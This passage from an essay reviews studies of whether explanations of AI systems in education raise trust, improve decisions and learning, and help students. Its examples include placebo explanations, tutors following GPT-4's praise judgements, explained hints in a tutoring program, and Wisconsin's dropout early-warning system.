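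Pupils who saw the placebo explanation didn't report more trust on any measure, but they accepted more recommendations than pupils who saw no explanation, as did pupils who saw the real one. Ooge and colleagues treat the higher acceptance in the real-explanation group as further evidence of trust. That is hard to believe, because the placebo raised acceptance but not reported trust. Perhaps any sentence beside a recommendation makes it look more official. One pupil in the placebo group wrote that since the algorithm recommended the exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm", while others noticed that the sentence explained nothing. Two pupils who had received no explanation thought they had been given a good one.

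With a dozen pupils per group, all of these differences are uncertain. A school that tests explanations should still include a placebo, because otherwise it can't tell whether students are responding to the reasons or just to the presence of text.

### What pupils and teachers want instead

Teachers have to trust a system both for themselves and on behalf of their pupils, and designers often assume that explanations will help. For *Tell Me Why*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that advises teachers on pupils' problem behaviour and explains its recommendations, reasoning that teachers trust advice less when it comes without reasons. Such trust could be misplaced. When Swamy and colleagues offered university educators two real explanations and a deliberately false one, some preferred the false one.

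Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, asked whom pupils and teachers would trust. They showed storyboards of AI in the classroom to 16 pupils and 15 teachers in Germany. In one storyboard, an AI system put pupils into groups and the teacher couldn't change them. The pupils said they trusted their teachers more than AI. Many of the teachers feared that pupils would trust AI more, because they would see a computer's decision as neutral but suspect a teacher of having a motive, such as separating the troublemakers.

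Both groups wanted a teacher to be able to overrule the software because they had concerns that an explanation wouldn't resolve. One 14-year-old worried that a typing mistake would make the system choose the wrong next task. A 16-year-old pointed out that the AI couldn't detect that she felt bad that day and wanted to work with her friends. A truthful explanation that the software had grouped students by test score would confirm that it hadn't accounted for this.

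Some teachers also had doubts about openness. One thought that a pupil might work under less pressure if he didn't know that the system would alert his teacher when he struggled. But the pupils wanted to know what data the system shared and with whom, so a school that hid these alerts could lose a good deal of their trust when they found out. The interviews dealt with imagined situations, because few schools in Germany use such software, and didn't test any explanation. They still suggest that pupils' trust in classroom AI depends partly on their trust in the teacher who supervises it.

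### The average over ninety studies

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of explainability and trust, published between 2017 and 2024 in many fields, and found an average correlation of about 0.2. They call this moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they give later in the article, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust.

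The studies' results also vary a lot around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.4, so a school can't assume that its own students will respond like the average.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that explanations create trust. Many of the 90 studies used questionnaires, and a student who likes a system will tend to say both that it is easy to understand and that she trusts it, even if nobody has explained anything to her. Randomised experiments like those on grading avoid this problem, so they are better evidence despite their small size.

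### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what they disclosed. Orgill and colleagues gave mainly accuracy figures, and Conijn and colleagues gave either accuracy or a general description. Neither experiment increased trust much. Ooge and colleagues explained individual recommendations, with some success, and a 2021 experiment by Conati and others found that students trusted a tutoring program's hints more when they could read the reasons for them. These results may mean that people want reasons for their own case rather than facts about the system.

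Two results don't fit that conclusion. In Kizilcec's study, disappointed students had the least trust in the high-transparency group, which got the most information about their own case. And *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports that students trusted a language model's essay scores significantly more after learning how SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features, works. That information is general and doesn't let a student check whether her own score is right.

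The difference in stakes between practice work and grading may explain more. The experiments in which explaining individual outputs raised trust involved practice exercises and hints, where a student loses little by following bad advice. A student disappointed by a grade reads an explanation differently from a satisfied one, and may be looking for a reason to accept the grade or for a mistake in it. To test whether explanations increase trust in grades, researchers therefore need to record what grades students expected and recruit enough students who will receive lower ones.

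Results also depend on how researchers measure trust. Questionnaires that include understanding or transparency make explanations look more effective than a plain question about trust does. Trust and felt understanding can be closely linked, as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found in an experiment outside education. Participants looked at charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with and without a language model's commentary. The commentary raised their trust, and about 94% of the increase was statistically linked to a rise in how well they felt they understood the system. People can feel they understand a system when they don't, so a false commentary might raise trust just as much.

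Most of these experiments measured trust within about an hour of the first explanation. Students and teachers who use a system for a year will see it make mistakes, and that experience may affect their trust more than any explanation they read on the first day. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (2025), a study of 41 chemistry teachers, treats trust as changing over time.

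To test whether explanations produce the right amount of trust, researchers would have to vary the quality of the system as well as the explanation. They could give half the students an accurate grader and half a poor one, with the same kind of explanation for both. If the explanation worked, trust would rise in the first group and fall in the second, and the students who asked for a check would be those with wrong marks.

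## Whether explanations improve decisions and learning

Even an explanation that people trust may not lead them to do anything useful. Suppose an early-warning system flags Leo and shows his teacher that low quiz marks raised his risk the most. The explanation helps Leo only if she reads it, understands it, and does something she wouldn't otherwise have done, such as going over the quiz topics with him, and if that improves his results. If each of these four steps succeeds 70% of the time once the previous one has, the explanation will help only about a quarter of the flagged students.

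### Tutors with AI advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow AI advice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people recruited online to judge whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise. Effective praise had to acknowledge something specific, such as the student's effort, so "good job" wasn't enough. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had settled the right answers beforehand.

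Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five conditions. In four of the conditions, they also saw the verdict of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since superseded. The researchers selected the messages so that GPT-4 judged 16 of every 20 correctly.

| What participants saw | Right answers: tutors | Right answers: others | Seconds per message: tutors | Seconds per message: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
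| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| AI verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 | 12.1 |

People were more accurate with the AI than without it, but in every condition they were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their accuracy over seeing only the AI's verdict, and both made them slower.

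Written reasons made tutors more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With the verdict alone, tutors gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 66% of the messages it had misjudged, and with written reasons this rose to 75%. Highlighting had no significant effect on how often tutors accepted the AI's wrong verdicts or rejected its correct ones.

Among the tutors, written reasons prevented about 0.8 of a mistake in the 16 messages the AI got right and caused about 0.4 of a mistake in the four it got wrong, so the extra mistakes cancelled out about half of the benefit. That balance depends on how often the AI is right. If tutors reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the reasons would cause more mistakes than they prevented. Chen and colleagues made sure the AI was right about the first five messages so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it early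 on, and this may have made them follow its later mistakes more often.

The tutors overruled correct advice more often than other participants, which Chen and colleagues present as a paradox of expertise. But the tutors, whose average age was 22, did no better than the others when neither group had AI. A participant who called every message effective would have scored 65%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a teacher with good judgement would use the same advice.

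### Other kinds of decision

Chen and colleagues' result is typical of research outside education. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on tasks such as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews. On average, people with AI did about two-thirds of a standard deviation better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

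Whether combining people with AI helped depended mainly on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, people were about 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. On bird photographs, the AI was also 73% accurate, while people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, a school should measure how well its teachers do alone before giving them a program's advice, because teachers who are weaker than the program may not notice its mistakes.

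*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analyzes 27 articles in which people had to choose between fixed categories. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. A difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person given advice with explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person given advice alone about 52.5% of the time.

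Even that estimate may be too high, because the benefit was 0.28 in the studies Haag judged most likely to be biased and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in the most rigorous ones. The benefit didn't differ significantly between explanations that listed important features, gave similar examples or used counterfactuals.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful interpretation. They re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined and found that participants in a typical study made about 30 decisions in a single session without ever learning which were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when an explanation is a sign of a mistake. When participants had explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person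 or the AI alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the range of uncertainty around this second figure includes zero.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback. This is plausible, but their evidence is too weak to establish it. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

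Explanations may be more useful for marking than for predicting failure, because teachers can check a mark much sooner than a prediction. A school could show a teacher an essay, the program's mark and its reasons, and then the mark that two experienced examiners agreed on. She could go through 50 of these in a few afternoons. A counsellor who looks at dropout warnings for 13-year-olds has to wait about five years to find out who graduated, and her own help may have changed the result.

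### Explained hints

The tutoring experiment in which explained hints raised students' trust also measured how much they learned. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021), university students used a program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up an exam timetable without clashes. The program compares how each student uses its buttons with how 110 earlier students used them. If a student behaves like those who learned little, for instance by repeatedly resetting the problem, the program gives her a hint to stop.

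Students in one group could click a button to ask why they had received a hint. They could then view up to six pages of explanation, including one that showed how the program had calculated the student's classification. In the researchers' example, the student matches patterns worth 432 of the 1,383 points for low learners and none of the 376 points for high learners.

The researchers recruited 72 students, but 25 used the program so well that they never received a hint. That left 30 students with access to explanations and 17 without. Six of the 30 never opened an explanation, mostly because they found the hint clear enough or hadn't wanted a hint. The researchers excluded these six, which weakens the comparison because students who choose to read explanations may differ in other ways.

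The remaining 24 also found the hints more helpful than the control group did and were keener to have them again. They didn't report a significantly better understanding of why they received the hints, though the explanations were meant to tell them this. Both groups learned about the same amount, with the 24 students making 49% of the possible improvement between the tests before and after the session, compared with 45% in the control group. With so few students, the true effect on learning could be a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

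Conati and colleagues then looked for kinds of student who had benefited. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, and more conscientious ones tended to learn less. The researchers suggest that diligent students follow a hint anyway, while others need a reason. However, they tested 11 characteristics, including reading ability, curiosity and visual memory. Even if none of these mattered, 11 independent tests would have a 43% chance of producing at least one apparently significant result.

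In the same study, people who enjoy demanding mental work (a trait called *need for cognition*) spent longer on the explanations. Time spent ranged from under a second to 140 seconds per hint. Poor readers tended to find the hints more confusing when explanations came with them, whereas good readers tended to find them less confusing. Adding several pages of text to a school's software may therefore mainly help students who already read well.

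### Explanations that open by themselves

A program can automatically show explanations to students who would benefit from them but don't open them. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tried this with the same program. They recruited only students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation appeared beside each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they closed the explanation within 27 seconds. A control group of 16 had to click to see the same explanations.

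Only seven students in the control group clicked to see an explanation. That group spent an average of 7 seconds per hint looking at explanations, while the prompted group spent 34 seconds. The encouraging message contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it still closed the explanation. The prompted students said they understood the hints better than the control group did. They also made 70% of the possible improvement between the two tests, compared with 20% in the control group.

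That difference is almost three standard deviations, which would put nearly every prompted student above the control group's average. Hardly any teaching method has an effect that large, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The control group's 20% is also surprisingly low. Students who had no explanations in the earlier experiment reached 45%, although they had a wider range of personalities.

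The prompted students may also have learned more because they noticed the hints, regardless of what the explanations contained. Students in a pilot study had looked at the explanation before the hint and been confused, so Bahel and colleagues changed the size and colour of the hint's text in the prompted version. An earlier trial had already found that the hints themselves improve learning. Two students in the control group read the explanations for far longer than anyone else and learned very little. To separate the effect of noticing the hints from that of the explanations, researchers could give a third group the same prominent hints beside a window of text that explains nothing.

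Changing the content of explanations may help too. Bahel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Hostetter and others with a program that teaches probability. The program advises students whether to solve a problem alone, solve it with the program or watch the program solve it. It gave students who mainly wanted to learn a different reason for its advice from those who mainly wanted to finish quickly, and these tailored reasons improved learning. The reasons justified following the advice but didn't explain how the program had arrived at it, and a tutor's encouragement might work in a similar way.

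### Seeing one's own skill estimates

Some evidence supports open learner models, such as skill bars. Conati and colleagues cite Long and Aleven's finding that such a display improved learning in an algebra tutor. They also cite a preliminary evaluation of a job interview program that seemed to help people judge themselves more accurately and interview better.

These studies support showing students an assessment, which is different from explaining how the software made it. A pupil who sees a short bar for fractions knows what to practise, even if she doesn't know how the program calculates the bar. Long and Aleven's tutor also made students judge their own knowledge first, and that reflection could improve learning even without the bars. This hardly matters to a school choosing tutoring software if the software works, but it matters to anyone who wants to cite the results as evidence for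 explainable AI.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In schools, a prediction usually has to pass through several people before it can help a pupil. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to predict whether the pupil would finish high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list twice a year that marked each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

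Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The system therefore ranked pupils sensibly, but reading the high-risk label as a prediction that a pupil would not graduate on time would have been wrong for more than two-thirds of the pupils who received it.

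The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the line between yellow and red. These pupils have almost the same predicted risk, so if red labels brought useful help, graduation rates should be higher just inside the red zone. They were 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a rise of nearly 12 points, so the labels may have made a considerable difference or none.

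This method can also miss some benefits, because it compares pupils labelled red with those labelled yellow, and a counsellor might help both. It covers only pupils near the line, not those at the greatest risk. About two-thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the scores, but the state kept no systematic record of what schools did with them, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. So if the labels had no effect, nobody can tell whether staff ignored them, had no help to offer, or offered help that didn't work.

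Perdomo and colleagues also found that predictions using test scores, absences and other facts about individual pupils were only slightly better than predictions using only facts about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and share of poor families. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. The researchers argue that the state could have raised graduation rates at least as much by helping struggling schools, without scoring any pupil.

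The argument for helping whole schools assumes that the available help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helps some of these pupils far more than others, it matters who gets it. This policy would also miss a pupil who is close to dropping out of a school where nearly everyone graduates. But it would be much easier to explain, because parents can understand and dispute a rule like "We fund schools where many pupils don't graduate" more easily than a score that combines 40 facts.

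Accurately explaining an individual score wouldn't have revealed one of the system's faults either. Perdomo and colleagues found it by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group of pupils. Among groups with the same actual graduation rate of 80%, the system predicted about a 35% chance of graduating for white pupils and about 60% for other pupils. Schools that worked through the list from the lowest score would therefore have reached white pupils first.

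Two randomised trials of early-warning systems had modest results. In the larger one, which the US education department ran in 73 schools, the system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year. Perdomo and colleagues say that it changed no other outcomes, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says that it also reduced course failure. The other trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Both trials compared schools that had a warning system with schools that didn't, so they can't show whether staff would do more for pupils if each warning came with reasons. A state could test this by giving every school the same warnings, adding reasons in a randomly chosen half of the schools, and recording what staff did next.

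### Predictions that people live up to

A warning that a pupil may not graduate is meant to prompt someone to act so that the pupil does graduate. But a pupil who hears about the warning could give up, making the prediction more likely to come true. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, used an online game about money to study how people react to predictions about themselves.

In one experiment, 566 participants played the borrower in a game where an investor can hand over 10 units. The borrower then receives 30 and can return any amount. Some participants learned that a machine-learning model had used their answers to a questionnaire to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, and that the investor had seen the prediction. On average, borrowers returned 12.2 units without a prediction, 13.5 when the model predicted that they would be generous, and 9.1 when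 it predicted that they would be selfish.

Wrong predictions had the largest effects. Borrowers whose questionnaires suggested they were generous returned 31% less when the model classified them as selfish, while correct predictions made no significant difference. Part of the drop occurred even when borrowers knew the investor hadn't seen the prediction. Bauer and Gill think people treat a score as a hint about how others expect them to behave. Some borrowers may also have told themselves that an investor who trusted them despite a bad score couldn't be expecting much.

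This game differs greatly from a classroom. The borrowers decided how to share money, which takes no ability or effort, whereas a student who hears that she will probably fail might work harder to prove the system wrong. Participants also had to say what they would do under each prediction before they knew which one they had received, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Bauer and Gill judged which predictions were wrong using a single survey question, which matched borrowers' actual behaviour only 63% of the time when the borrowers saw no prediction.

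The possibility is still serious enough for schools to test it before they show students their risk scores. If a wrong warning discourages a student and she fails, the school will record the warning as correct, and the system will look more accurate than it is. The borrowers knew roughly how the model worked but not why it had classified them the way it did. Explanations might have protected them by showing that a score was based on something trivial, or might have made a wrong score more convincing.

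A college could reduce the risk by changing what it tells students. Telling Ana "You will probably fail physics" might lead her to expect failure and do worse as a result. The college could instead say, "Students with your scores often find the mechanics unit hard, and there is a class on Thursday," which gives her something to do. A college with a few hundred flagged students could run an experiment in a single term to test whether the second message works better.

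### Appeals

These experiments measured accuracy, reliance, learning, graduation and generosity. None followed anyone through an appeal, although many people want explanations so that students can challenge wrong decisions. It is therefore unclear whether a student who receives reasons for her mark is more likely to get a mistake corrected.

Explanations could help or harm. They can reveal a mistake in the data that a student wouldn't otherwise have known about, such as Ana's mistyped physics score. But in Chen and colleagues' study, written reasons made participants more willing to accept wrong verdicts, so a student who reads a fluent paragraph about her weak evidence may accept a mark that is too low. Students who read well and have confident parents may also benefit more from the same explanation.

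A fall in appeals wouldn't show whether explanations help, because the reasons given for marks could have satisfied students whose marks were right or discouraged students whose marks were wrong from appealing. An exam board could test this by giving reasons to a random half of its candidates and having examiners re-mark a sample of scripts from both halves, whether or not the candidates appealed. The re-marking would identify wrong marks in each sample, and the board could then compare the two halves by the share of those marks that candidates had challenged and the share that it had corrected.
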